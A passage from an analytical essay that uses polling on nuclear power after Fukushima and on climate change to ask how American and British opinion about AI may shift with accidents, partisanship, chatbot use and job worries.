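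The highest figure, 77% in favor of nuclear energy, comes from the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026). Gallup and Pew ask about nuclear energy in their own regular surveys, whereas Bisconti has long worked with the industry, and her firm's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* thanks outside supporters of the firm's research. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, has criticized polls for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute that ask about renewing the licenses of plants that meet "federal safety standards", arguing that people will assume this means current standards. Bisconti's license question uses the same phrase, and 87% of respondents agree.

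But that can't explain the 77%, because her main question is almost identical to Gallup's. In 2025, 28% of Bisconti's respondents were opposed, which leaves about 72% in favor, compared with 61% in Gallup's poll. In both polls, 29% were strongly in favor, so the whole 11-point gap is among people who "somewhat" favor nuclear energy.

Two differences in method probably account for much of the gap. Gallup telephones a random sample, while Bisconti draws on an online panel of 3.5 million people, presumably volunteers. In 2025 she asked respondents to rate the importance of reliable, affordable and clean electricity before mentioning nuclear energy, which may have made them think of its benefits. That would not sway people with firm views, but it could easily move others from "somewhat oppose" to "somewhat favor". About two-thirds of her 2026 respondents chose one of those two answers.

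Bisconti's figures for public support are probably too high, but the upward trend is sound, because Gallup and Pew also found support rising. Her respondents' views also seem easy to change, at least for a few minutes. In 2025, opposition fell from 28% to 15% after she showed them one chart of how much of the time different kinds of power plant run at full output.

Perceived need for energy may drive the long swings in opinion. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, concludes in *Nuclear Cognition* that the swings follow worries about energy scarcity much more closely than fear of accidents. Bisconti found that 44% of people who call energy a very serious problem strongly favor nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. Both the Institute and Bisconti would like this explanation to be true, since it implies that the public can be won over. Still, it fits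 the 2016 slump better than Fukushima does. Climate change may matter too, because 40% of supporters told Pew that they favor nuclear power mainly as a clean or low-carbon source.

### The same people before and after

All of these American series are repeated cross-sections, but there is panel data from Switzerland. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) reports on 790 people who were surveyed in autumn 2010 and again straight after Fukushima. Acceptance and trust had fallen, and people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power less favorably. But the relationships between these attitudes hadn't changed. People who had trusted the operators and authorities more before the accident still tended to trust them more, and perceived benefits still helped to determine who accepted nuclear power.

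A third survey followed in October 2011. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, analysed the 463 people who had answered all three surveys and found a moderate average drop in acceptance, with high correlations between the surveys. If five people rated their acceptance at 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 before an accident and at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 afterwards, the average would drop by a full point, but the correlation would be perfect because everyone's rating fell by the same amount. The Swiss results were less uniform, but they look closer to this than to a few supporters becoming fierce opponents while everyone else's views stayed the same.

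The panel covered only German-speaking Switzerland, and many participants dropped out before the third survey. If the people who changed their minds most were more likely to drop out, the results would make attitudes look more stable than they were. The panel also ended seven months after the accident, which is too soon to measure a lasting effect. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, a later Swiss study, notes that news coverage of the benefits of nuclear energy eventually returned to roughly its earlier level.

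### One accident, 41 countries

Fukushima also changed public opinion much more in some countries than in others. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed responses from 23,331 people in 41 countries. The data came from a poll conducted 10 to 30 days after the accident by WIN-Gallup International, a network separate from the American firm Gallup. The analysis left out Japan, which had experienced the accident directly, and Morocco, where support for nuclear power had apparently risen by 20%.

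Average support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell by 1 point in Colombia, 12 in South Korea, 14 in China and 19 in Iraq, but did not fall in Spain.

These figures depend on people's memory of their earlier views. The pollsters asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what they had thought beforehand. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change, because the questions reminded people of a reason to have changed. On the other hand, they counted only people who switched sides, so they missed shifts such as from somewhat to strongly opposed.

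They then tested what made the drop larger in some countries:

- Distance: support fell more in countries nearer Japan, but the effect vanished when they excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam.
- New reactors under construction: support fell more where companies were building them, but this result depended on China and Russia.
- Existing nuclear power: countries that produced it were more favorable before the accident, but their support fell by about as much as elsewhere.
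- Press freedom: it made no clear difference to the size of the drop.

An earlier analysis of the same poll found that support fell more in countries farther from the accident. The results differed partly because the teams excluded different countries and partly because they modelled the data differently. With only 41 countries, including or excluding a few can change the result.

Part of the variation arises because countries with more supporters could lose more of them. Support in China fell 14 points from 84%, a net loss of one supporter in six, compared with about one in eleven across all 41 countries. China's fall was three times the average in points, but less than twice the average as a share of supporters.

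National circumstances probably explain much of the rest, because the accident raised a pressing question only where people already had reason to doubt their own reactors. People near Japan had more reason to fear the radiation, and some of their countries face similar earthquakes and tsunamis. German and Belgian newspapers also wrote a lot about what the accident meant for their own countries, while British ones wrote less. Poortinga (2013) found that support held up well in Britain but collapsed in Japan.

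According to *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018), Chinese people's perception of the risk had partly returned to its earlier level years after the accident, but they were still more opposed than before to a plant in their own city. Americans' opposition to local plants has also persisted.

### Living near a plant

People who live near reactors view nuclear energy more favorably than the general public does, as we would expect if direct exposure to a technology reduces fear. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* reports that in Bisconti's 2022 survey of people living within 10 miles of American plants, 88% had a positive opinion of nuclear energy, compared with 77% of the general public. Of these nearby residents, 86% would have accepted a small new reactor at the nearest plant, compared with 70% of the general public when Bisconti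 asked a similar question in 2026.

An obvious alternative explanation is that opponents move away or never move in. Suppose a town starts with the national split of 77 supporters and 23 opponents per 100 people. For support to reach 88% without anyone changing their mind, about 12 of the 23 opponents would have to leave or stay away, while every supporter stayed. That could plausibly happen over several decades, and most plants have been running that long. Of the 94 American reactors operating in 2025, 85 started up in the 1970s or 1980s, according to Pew Research Center. Many residents of 2022 must have moved in knowing the plant was there, and those who minded it had decades to leave. If supporters also moved in for jobs at the plant, fewer opponents would need to be missing.

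Economic interest could also change opinions, even without greater familiarity. Latré and colleagues cite research finding that regions dependent on the oil industry became more favorable to drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Presumably this wasn't because people there had come to think drilling was safe.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before a plant opened and for years afterwards, including those who moved away. A survey of current neighbors can't separate them. But the national comparison suggests that familiarity has a limited effect on how much support falls after bad news, since support fell about as much after Fukushima in countries with reactors as in countries without them.

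### What carries over to AI

Public opinion would probably follow a similar pattern after an AI incident. An accident can move opinion within weeks, and about 40% of the change may be gone a year later. If an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised concern about AI by 10 points, about 6 of those points might remain the following summer. This is a rough guess based on two poll questions about one nuclear accident, but it fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which interest fades but not to zero.

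Support for nuclear power seems to have depended on whether people thought they needed the electricity. Concern about AI could likewise fall as people come to rely on it, even if the technology becomes no safer. If opposition to data centres behaves like opposition to nuclear plants, it will outlast the news that started it. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant there.

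Nuclear accidents are a weaker comparison for AI's other harms. A reactor accident is one visible event at a known place, so pollsters know what to ask about and when, and people can judge how far away they are. A rogue AI agent may do its damage over several weeks in computers on three continents, and experts may argue for months about what happened.

Few people ever work with a reactor. Most know nuclear power from the news, and people who live near a plant mostly know it as a place that runs without incident. Many people use AI every day, so they can base their opinions on far more than news of accidents. But American reactors have changed little since the 1980s, so 30 years without an accident at a nearby plant are decent evidence about the next year, while a good year with a chatbot is much weaker evidence about the model that replaces it.

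After Three Mile Island, two-thirds of Americans wanted to cut back nuclear operations until the rules were stricter, and the industry changed its safety practices. Reacting after an accident works for AI only if people can recover from the first serious one.

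## Climate change: wide awareness, slow and divided demand

Americans have been hearing about global warming for almost four decades. As with the gravest risks from AI, experts described the danger before most people could see any sign of it, the worst harm lies in the future, and the remedies cost money now. Unlike nuclear power, which had Three Mile Island, warming has had no single accident that drew the whole country's attention at once, so it is a good case for studying how time alone affects public opinion.

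### Polls since the late 1980s

Awareness of climate change spread quickly in the United States. Nisbet and Myers (2007), in *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming*, reviewed hundreds of questions from more than 70 surveys. Well under half of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1986, but a majority had by the autumn of 1988, after a very hot summer. By 2006, about nine in ten had heard of global warming. Pollsters had switched from asking about the "greenhouse effect" to asking about "global warming", but the change in wording is very unlikely to explain such a large rise.

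Worry has gone up and down. Gallup has asked since 1989 how much people worry about global warming, and these are the shares who answered "a great deal":

| Year | Worry a great deal |
| --- | --- |
| 2004 | 26% |
| 2007 | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2017 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% |

The figures for 2004, 2007 and 2010 come from The Journalist's Resource, and the rest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Worry rose by 5 points a year between 2004 and 2007, fell by 4 points a year until 2011, and then recovered. In 2026 it was 3 points higher than in 2007. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults in 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to UPI (2026). If the 2007 sample was about as large, the margin of error for the difference is almost 6 points, so worry may not have risen between those years.

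The swings partly fit Wlezien's thermostat model, in which people want more of a policy when the government does less. Worry was low under Obama and dipped under Biden, who both acted on climate. It was high in Trump's first term and is high again in his second. Gallup suggests the latest reversal of climate policy may be keeping worry up. But worry was also low in 2004 under George W. Bush, and the 2017 survey came just weeks after Trump took office, before he had changed much.

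Beliefs moved more slowly than worry. The share of Americans who expect warming to threaten their way of life during their lifetime rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026, about 0.7 points a year. The most careful long series of surveys is Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights*, which the Stanford professor Jon Krosnick has led since 1997. His team interviews random national samples and has always used the term "global warming" and defined it, so the results are unusually easy to compare over time.

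In their 2024 report, Bo MacInnis and Krosnick say the most striking thing about the results is their "overall consistency", according to a summary by the American Nuclear Society. In 2006 and 2007, 85% of respondents agreed that the earth had probably been warming over the past century. The share was 69% in 2015, 83% in 2020 and 75% in 2024. The 2024 figure was 10 points lower than the first, despite 18 years of storms, wildfires and news about them.

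The issue public, the group that cares intensely about a topic, has grown slowly. The share of Americans who said global warming was of great personal importance to them rose from 9% in 1997 to 21% in 2024, less than half a point a year. The share was 26% in 2020, although the fall since then could be due to chance.

Most people tell pollsters they are worried about climate change, and about a fifth care a great deal. In spring 2026, 66% of Americans were at least "somewhat worried" and 29% were "very worried", according to George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Gallup's top two answers also add up to 66%. The polls differ only in how many people choose the top answer, probably because one words it "very" and the other "a great deal".

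Few of them have treated warming as a national priority, and for decades hardly anyone named it as the country's most important problem. It doesn't stand out even among environmental worries. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 50% worried a great deal about polluted lakes and rivers, and 46% about the environmental impact of AI data centres. Concern about data centres, which hardly existed five years ago, has caught up with concern about warming, which scientists and campaigners have pressed since the 1980s.

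### How the parties moved apart

When global warming first drew political attention, Republicans and Democrats showed similar interest and concern. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Republican state officials supported, and sometimes led, efforts to pass clean energy laws. Then national politicians took sides. Cutting emissions requires taxes and regulation, which the parties had long disagreed about, and Republican voters are more likely to live and work in places that depend on oil, gas or coal jobs. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups spent decades arguing against regulation. Meanwhile Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, became the issue's most famous advocate with his film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

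Supporters followed their politicians because few people read climate research and most adopt the views of people they already trust. Frank, a hypothetical Republican in Indiana, believes in 2001 that pollution is warming the planet, though he has given it little thought. Over the next ten years, the senators he votes for and the radio host he listens to tell him that the danger is exaggerated. He hears the opposite mainly from people he disagrees with on other issues. By 2011 he thinks natural changes are causing the warming. His neighbour, a Democrat who listens to other politicians and programmes, has become more certain that people are causing it, although neither has learned any climate science and both have lived through the same weather.

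The weather itself became a subject of political argument. Bohr (2017), in *Is it hot in here or is it just me*, recalls that in February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, threw a snowball across the Senate floor to cast doubt on reports of a record warm year. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) traces the habit back to the summer of 1988 and finds politicians and activists on both sides using anecdotes about the weather to tell the public about climate science.

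Gallup's figures show the result. The table gives the share of each group who attribute warming to pollution from human activities, and the share who worry about it a great deal:

| Group | Human cause, 2001 | Human cause, 2026 | Worry, average 2009–2016 | Worry, average since 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | 49% | 69% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | 29% | 45% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | 15% | 11% |

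On the cause of warming, the gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62. If each group made up a third of the public, the national figure would be:

2001: (72 + 59 + 52) ÷ 3 = 61%

2026: (90 + 65 + 28) ÷ 3 = 61%

The total alone makes it look as if nobody has changed their mind in 25 years. The groups aren't exactly equal in size, but their movements still nearly cancel out in Gallup's actual 2026 total of 64%. They don't cancel out on worry, because independents moved in the same direction as Democrats, while worry among Republicans was already low and had little room to fall. Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

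Each survey sampled different people, so some of the gap's growth could reflect people changing parties to suit their views on climate, but this can't explain much of it. For departures alone to cut the share of Republicans who blamed human activity from 52% to 28%, 33 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave the party, all of them from that group, with nobody who shared their view joining. Some did leave, and younger and older Republicans may differ, but most of the change must have come from Republicans who changed their minds or from new Republicans who already doubted that human activity was to blame.

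The polls are less helpful for determining whether politicians led the public or followed it. Politicians watch polls, and a senator from a coal state may be repeating what his voters already think. Influence probably runs in both directions.

Demand for policy is as divided as belief. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026, in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate. In the ten years Pew has asked, the gap has never been smaller than 51 points. National concern can also rise almost entirely because of one side. Coren's *More Americans than ever say climate is a "major threat"* reports that the share who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 40% in 2013 to 57% in 2019, with almost no change among Republicans.

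### Politicians, the economy and the news

Worry about climate change swung between 2004 and 2010, though the scientific consensus hardly changed. To explain the swing, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (*Shifting public opinion on climate change*, 2012) combined 74 surveys from January 2002 to December 2010 into a quarterly index of concern.

The surveys asked different questions, so their results normally couldn't be combined. The method, devised by the political scientist James Stimson, gets around this by comparing each question's results mainly with its own results at other times. If agreement with one question rises from 40% to 44% between two quarters, and agreement with another rises from 60% to 66%, both have risen by a tenth, so the index also rises by about a tenth, regardless of the questions' levels.

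Brulle and colleagues then compared the index with measures of several possible causes. Signals from politicians, which they call elite cues, and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely depended on elite cues and the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none. In a later brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that education alone was unlikely to raise concern.

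The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The data cover nine years, or 36 quarters, which is few for testing so many causes, and they include only one deep recession. That recession overlapped with a change of president and a fight in Congress over a climate bill, so it is hard to say which of the three lowered concern.

A footnote reveals a more serious problem. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to their model, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. Once the model included how worried Americans were in spring, for example, information about politicians, the economy or the news did not measurably improve its prediction for summer. Brulle and colleagues left this term out of their main results, arguing that it can wrongly absorb the effects of causes that change slowly. This is reasonable, because if unemployment stays high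 for two years, last quarter's concern already reflects it. But for readers who don't accept the argument, the study no longer supports a ranking of the factors.

The finding on weather may come from the method, because a national index can't detect opposite effects in different regions. In the winter of 2026, 65% of people in the West told Gallup it had been warmer than usual, and 65% in the East said it had been colder. If each half of the country reacted to its own weather, the national index might not change. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, by Carmichael and Brulle, extended the analysis to 2001–2013 and found that weather did influence concern. Politicians and the economy still mattered, and scientific information still had no effect.

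### A hot week

To test whether direct exposure changes minds, researchers need people whose exposure is unrelated to their opinions. Weather works well for this because nobody chooses whether the week before a pollster calls is hotter than normal. Using five Pew surveys from 2006 to 2008, the political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched each respondent's zip code to the local weather and compared people whose past week had been unusually warm with those whose past week had been unusually cool.

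The surveys asked whether there was solid evidence that the earth had been getting warmer, and an average of 73% said yes. According to *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming, researchers find* (2012), agreement rose by one percentage point for every 3°F that the past week's temperature was above normal, and fell by a similar amount in cool weeks. In an early draft of the study, going from unusually cool weather (4.3°F below normal) to unusually hot weather (14.7°F above) raised belief by about six points, according to Legal Planet's *You do need a weatherman to know which way the political winds* (2009).

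Heat waves had a larger effect. Egan and Mullin found that belief was 5.0 to 5.9 points higher among people who had lived through at least seven days of temperatures 10°F or more above normal in the previous three weeks. But once 12 days had passed since a heat wave, people's answers were no different from anyone else's.

One of the five surveys dates from January 2007. Pew Research Center's report on it, *Global Warming* (2007), is subtitled "Public Views Unchanged by Unusual Weather". That finding is compatible with Egan and Mullin's. If the whole country had been 6°F above normal, their estimate would imply a rise of two points, which Pew could not have distinguished from chance. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing thousands of people by their local weather.

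Gallup has found larger shifts in opinion after warm winters. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, solid majorities said the winter had been unusually warm, and worry about warming was at least 5 points higher than the year before. These are only three years, and an election campaign or a new president could have caused some of the rise in two of them. People also tend to perceive the weather they expect. Among those who thought the 2026 winter had been warmer, 68% blamed human-caused climate change, compared with 45% of those who thought it had been colder.

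### Wildfires and the ballot

Voting to pay for a remedy to climate change costs people money, unlike simply believing that the earth is warming. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) examines votes on four Californian ballot measures in three elections. One was a 2006 proposal to spend $4 billion on clean energy, funded by a tax on oil producers. Because fires break out in different places at different times, Hazlett and Mildenberger could compare places that had recently had a fire nearby with places that hadn't.

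Support for the measures was 5 to 6 points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, but the difference nearly disappeared beyond 15 kilometres. The effect was concentrated in areas that mostly vote Democratic and was nearly zero in Republican ones, even though a nearby fire is about as direct as exposure gets.

Hazlett and Mildenberger think that experience makes people act mainly where they already believe in climate change. The 2035 Initiative's public summary of the study says the effect holds only among voters who accept climate science. That goes too far, because the study measured how areas voted, not how individuals did. Republicans live in Democratic areas too, and a fire could change a town's result by changing who votes or who still lives there, without changing anyone's mind.

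Even at its largest, the effect on a statewide result is small. If 2% of voters lived within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, a 6-point rise among them would add about 0.1 points to the statewide result.

### Seventy-three studies

There are so many studies of weather and opinion that it is easy to pick one to suit an argument. Howe, Marlon and colleagues reviewed 73 of them in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019) and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme weather on opinion.

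The results depend on how researchers measure experience. Of 32 studies that relied on people's own reports, 27 found a link between experiencing unusual weather and believing in or worrying about climate change. Among studies that used weather records, some found a small, short-lived effect of recent heat, and others found no effect. Rain mostly made no difference, and British studies of floods had conflicting results.

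The self-reports are suspect because opinion can shape what people think they have experienced. Howe and colleagues found several studies in which people who were already worried were more likely to say their local weather had warmed. In spring 2026, 46% of Americans told the George Mason researchers they had personally experienced the effects of global warming. That figure reflects both the weather and the opinions that personal experience is supposed to explain.

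The most demanding studies follow opinion over time, and those in the review mostly found little or no effect of local temperature. Newer work has found effects. Gazmararian and Milner (2026), in *Experience and self-interest*, used a panel of 9,500 Americans interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014, apparently the same panel used in one of the earlier studies. They compared changes in the views of people who had experienced extreme heat or wildfire with changes among similar people who hadn't. Support for climate policy rose by 2 points after extreme heat and by 4 after wildfire, and the rise lasted up to two years.

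The rise came only in places that stand to lose the most from warming. In counties where economists project limited damage, heat and fire had no effect on people's views, so a national average would hide most of the change. Gazmararian and Milner think self-interest explains this better than party does, and they cite several studies in which Republicans and conservatives also responded to climate shocks. This complicates the California result but doesn't overturn it. Both studies suggest that the same event changes some people's views and not others', but their explanations of what separates the two groups differ.

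Long-term warming may shift opinion even though a single hot week does not. The largest American study in the review covered 348,500 survey answers from 1999 to 2017 and found slightly more worry in states with higher average temperatures. *Climate Politics in the United States*, an analysis of local election results from 2000 to 2020, found that the Democratic vote share rose where the local climate changed more. These effects are small and take many years to build up, so they would help little if a danger arrived in three years.

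### A law from one party

In 2009 a climate bill passed the House of Representatives, though more than one in six Democrats voted against it, and it died in the Senate the next year. By 2022, 34 years after the hot summer that made warming famous, Democrats were much more united. That year they passed the Inflation Reduction Act through an evenly split Senate without a Republican vote. It is the most important American climate law so far.

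Partisan sorting helped to produce that law by making climate a priority for one party, but it also made the law easy to undo. Insurance Journal reports that Trump's second administration has quickly reversed many of the policies that promoted clean technology. Among Democrats, 69% now think the United States and other countries won't do enough, up 18 points in four years. Sam Rowan, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that temperature shocks and natural disasters don't seem to lead to climate reforms at any level of government worldwide.

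Nearly everyone had heard of global warming by 2006, but the level of worry in 2026 was about the same as in 2007. The passage of time after 1988 did not by itself turn awareness into demand for action. Over those decades, politicians had time to take positions and voters had time to learn them, so by the time extreme weather reached people, they already knew what their side thought about it.

People can't learn anything about the climate from a hot week without interpreting it, which gives politicians room to interpret it for them. Some harms from AI will need less interpretation, since a worker whose employer replaces her with software knows why she lost her job. Others, such as damage by a rogue agent, will need more. Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on concern about AI in June 2026, whereas they were already 20 points apart on the cause of global warming in 2001.

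## Direct exposure: use, work and news of incidents

People can often recognise AI's effects on their own lives more easily than climate change in a hot week. This is one reason to expect them to change their minds when AI affects them directly, however long they have known about it. If direct exposure drives opinion, heavy users and workers at companies that adopt AI should change their views first, and people who never use it should change last. If elapsed time drives opinion, all these groups should change at about the same speed.

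Under either explanation, exposure could make people warmer toward AI or more worried about it. Carol, the hypothetical dental receptionist, liked her clinic's chatbot, and then the clinic cut its front-desk staff by half. Both experiences are direct exposure, and the effects of such experiences on opinion could cancel out across a whole country.

Concern about AI barely changed in the United States as a whole while chatbot use grew, which contradicts the simplest version of the exposure theory, that more contact brings more concern. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, although a change in wording may account for part of the rise. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. If concern grew by 5 points with every 10-point rise in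 use, it would have grown by 8 points.

### Users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one from February and March 2026 and one from June and July. It divides people by how often they used AI in the past month. Non-users never did, light users did at most a few times, and heavy users did "many times" or almost every day. The table shows what they expected AI's impact on the country to be over the next 10 years:

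| Group | Negative, Feb–Mar | Negative, Jun–Jul | Positive, Feb–Mar | Positive, Jun–Jul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users | 46% | 54% | 11% | 9% |
| Light users | 47% | 40% | 15% | 14% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 29% | 23% | 29% |

Heavy users were much less gloomy than non-users in both surveys, and the gap grew from 12 points to 25. Use may be making opinions diverge, but the groups are small (the first survey had 195 non-users), and after allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the 8-point rise among non-users is about 12 points.

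The groups also contained different people each time, because the centre sorted respondents by their current use. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of the public, and almost-daily users shrank from 22% to 16%. Suppose a woman who used AI daily in February already disliked it, and stopped using it in April. By June, her move would make the heavy users look more positive about AI and the non-users more negative, although her opinion had not changed. If many people did this, it would produce the pattern in the table.

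The centre interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it could group them by their AI use in February and track each group's opinions. So far it has published individual changes only for the whole panel, where the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

Opposition to local data centres rose by almost the same amount in all three groups, 11 points among non-users and 12 among both light and heavy users, so using AI probably had little to do with the rise.

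Heavy users of AI and non-users mostly agree about its harms. In the summer survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected it to be bad for privacy. They disagree much more about its benefits. In the earlier survey, 72% of heavy users and only 31% of non-users expected AI to help medical research. Majorities of both groups (63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users) think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

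A British survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025 found a similar pattern. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked respondents to rate AI chatbots from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and the average was 56.7. People who used chatbots at least weekly rated them 19 points higher than everyone else did, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics.

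The odds that regular users worried about the risks were also only 0.35 times the odds for other people, but most people who used chatbots every week were still worried. In the whole sample, 70% were worried and about 68% were regular users. Ignoring the adjustments, an odds ratio of 0.35 therefore means that roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of the others were worried.

### Did use change their minds?

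Selection, meaning that people who already liked AI were more likely to take it up, could produce the whole British gap. Imagine 100 people, half of whom rate AI at 75 and half at 35. If 45 of the enthusiasts and 25 of the sceptics become regular users, the users' average rating is:

(45 × 75 + 25 × 35) ÷ 70 = 61

The other 30 people average:

(5 × 75 + 25 × 35) ÷ 30 = 42

The gap is 19 points, the same as in the survey, even though nobody has changed their mind. The real survey's adjustments for age, gender, education and politics don't remove this problem, because two people who match on all four can still feel differently about AI before they try it.

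The British figures may also be unusual because of the sample. Enock and Margetts recruited it through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for studies, and 93% of the participants had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study that they cite found that 58% of the British public had.

Studies that follow people over time can rule out some of this. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Participants reported growing dependence on AI, but both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. Familiarity may make AI seem ordinary. But the sample is small, and news events during that period could also explain the change.

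Learners of a second language warmed to AI much faster. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), 60% of the participants began sceptical or unsure. After practising conversation with AI, 75% were more positive. Those who paused more while speaking, a sign that they were struggling, warmed to it less. This suggests that the quality of the experience matters, though learners who have just finished a study may also give positive answers to be polite.

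Assigning people to different kinds of use gives a more direct test. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which people talked to an AI for 28 days and were then asked whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The share who preferred AI rose from 32% to 43% among those assigned to personal conversations and from 25% to 34% among those who could talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics (20% to 19%). A month of use changed preferences about personal conversations only among people who could have them. Finding a chatbot good at discussing a divorce gives someone no evidence about whether AI agents will escape human control.

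In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers gave users of a discussion platform one of four AI tools and asked about their attitudes before and after, including whether AI should be regulated. On one of the attitude questions, no tool had an effect distinguishable from chance.

None of these studies settles whether using AI makes people less afraid of it. A study could settle this by offering a random half of its sample free access to a good chatbot and asking both halves a year later how worried they are about AI. Such a study is getting harder to run because about half of American adults already use chatbots, which leaves fewer people for the comparison group.

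### The young exception

Young adults use chatbots more than older people but worry more about AI, which suggests that using AI does not make people comfortable with it. Their concern has also risen the most since 2023 in Pew Research Center's surveys. In February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 65% of under-30s think AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. AP-NORC's October poll also found more concern among under-30s than among people over 60, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

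A September CBS News/YouGov poll, however, found that views didn't closely follow age. The other three polls deserve more weight because this one used an opt-in sample, and Pew's comparison of survey methods found such samples especially unreliable for adults under 30.

Heavy users can be warmer towards AI overall even if young people as a whole are gloomier about it, provided young users are warmer than young non-users. The claim that young people use AI most is also only roughly true. In Annenberg's summer survey, 46% of people aged 30 to 49 were heavy users, compared with 37% of under-30s.

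Young adults may use AI because their courses and first jobs require it. If so, they are less likely than other users to have chosen it out of enthusiasm. They also have the most to lose if AI replaces entry-level work. Using a chatbot can show a 23-year-old that it is useful, but also that it can do the job she is applying for, which may matter more to her.

### Work

In August 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The share was 13% in 2017, when Gallup first asked the question, so half of the nine-year rise came in the last year. If Gallup interviewed about 500 workers each time, the margin of error on the seven-point change would be about 5 points, so last year's rise is probably real but could be quite small.

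dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* gives the details. Worry among college graduates jumped from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as chatbots appeared, then stood still until the latest rise took it to 25%. Among workers without a degree it rose by 8 points in the past year, to 29%. Concern about older threats, such as layoffs for other reasons and cuts in wages, stayed about the same.

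The largest difference is between age groups. In 2017 and 2018, workers under 45 and those over 45 were about equally worried. The share of younger workers who worry has since grown to 34%, while the share of older workers has been fairly steady and is now 19%. Time alone can't explain this gap, because both groups have lived through the same nine years. But the gap doesn't prove that direct exposure is responsible either. An article about AI replacing accountants could worry a 30-year-old more than a 62-year-old because the younger worker has decades of work ahead.

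A separate Gallup survey allows a comparison by workplace. Between February 4 and 19, 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults, of whom about half used AI at work, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026). The share who thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years had risen from 15% in 2025 to 18%. At organisations that had adopted AI, it was 23%. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* adds that about 41% of employees worked for such organisations. From these figures, the share among all other workers must be about:

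(18 − 0.41 × 23) ÷ 0.59 = 15%

So workers at organisations with AI were about 8 points more likely to expect to lose their jobs.

Selection is less of a problem here than in the surveys of chatbot users, because most workers don't decide whether their employer buys AI. If people who like AI sought out employers that use it, workers there would probably seem less afraid. Differences in the kind of work could still explain the gap. Software companies adopt AI early, and programmers would have reason to fear it even if their own employer had never bought any. Employees at organisations with AI were also more likely to say that their employer was letting people go (23%, compared with 16% elsewhere), so some may have been reacting to layoffs rather than to AI.

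Most of the worried 27% in Gallup's August survey can't have lost a job to AI. Unemployment was 4.1%, and AI's overall effect on employment was still modest, though there were signs of weaker hiring for junior workers in the most exposed occupations. For most of them, the worry must come from the news, from watching colleagues, or from trying the tools themselves.

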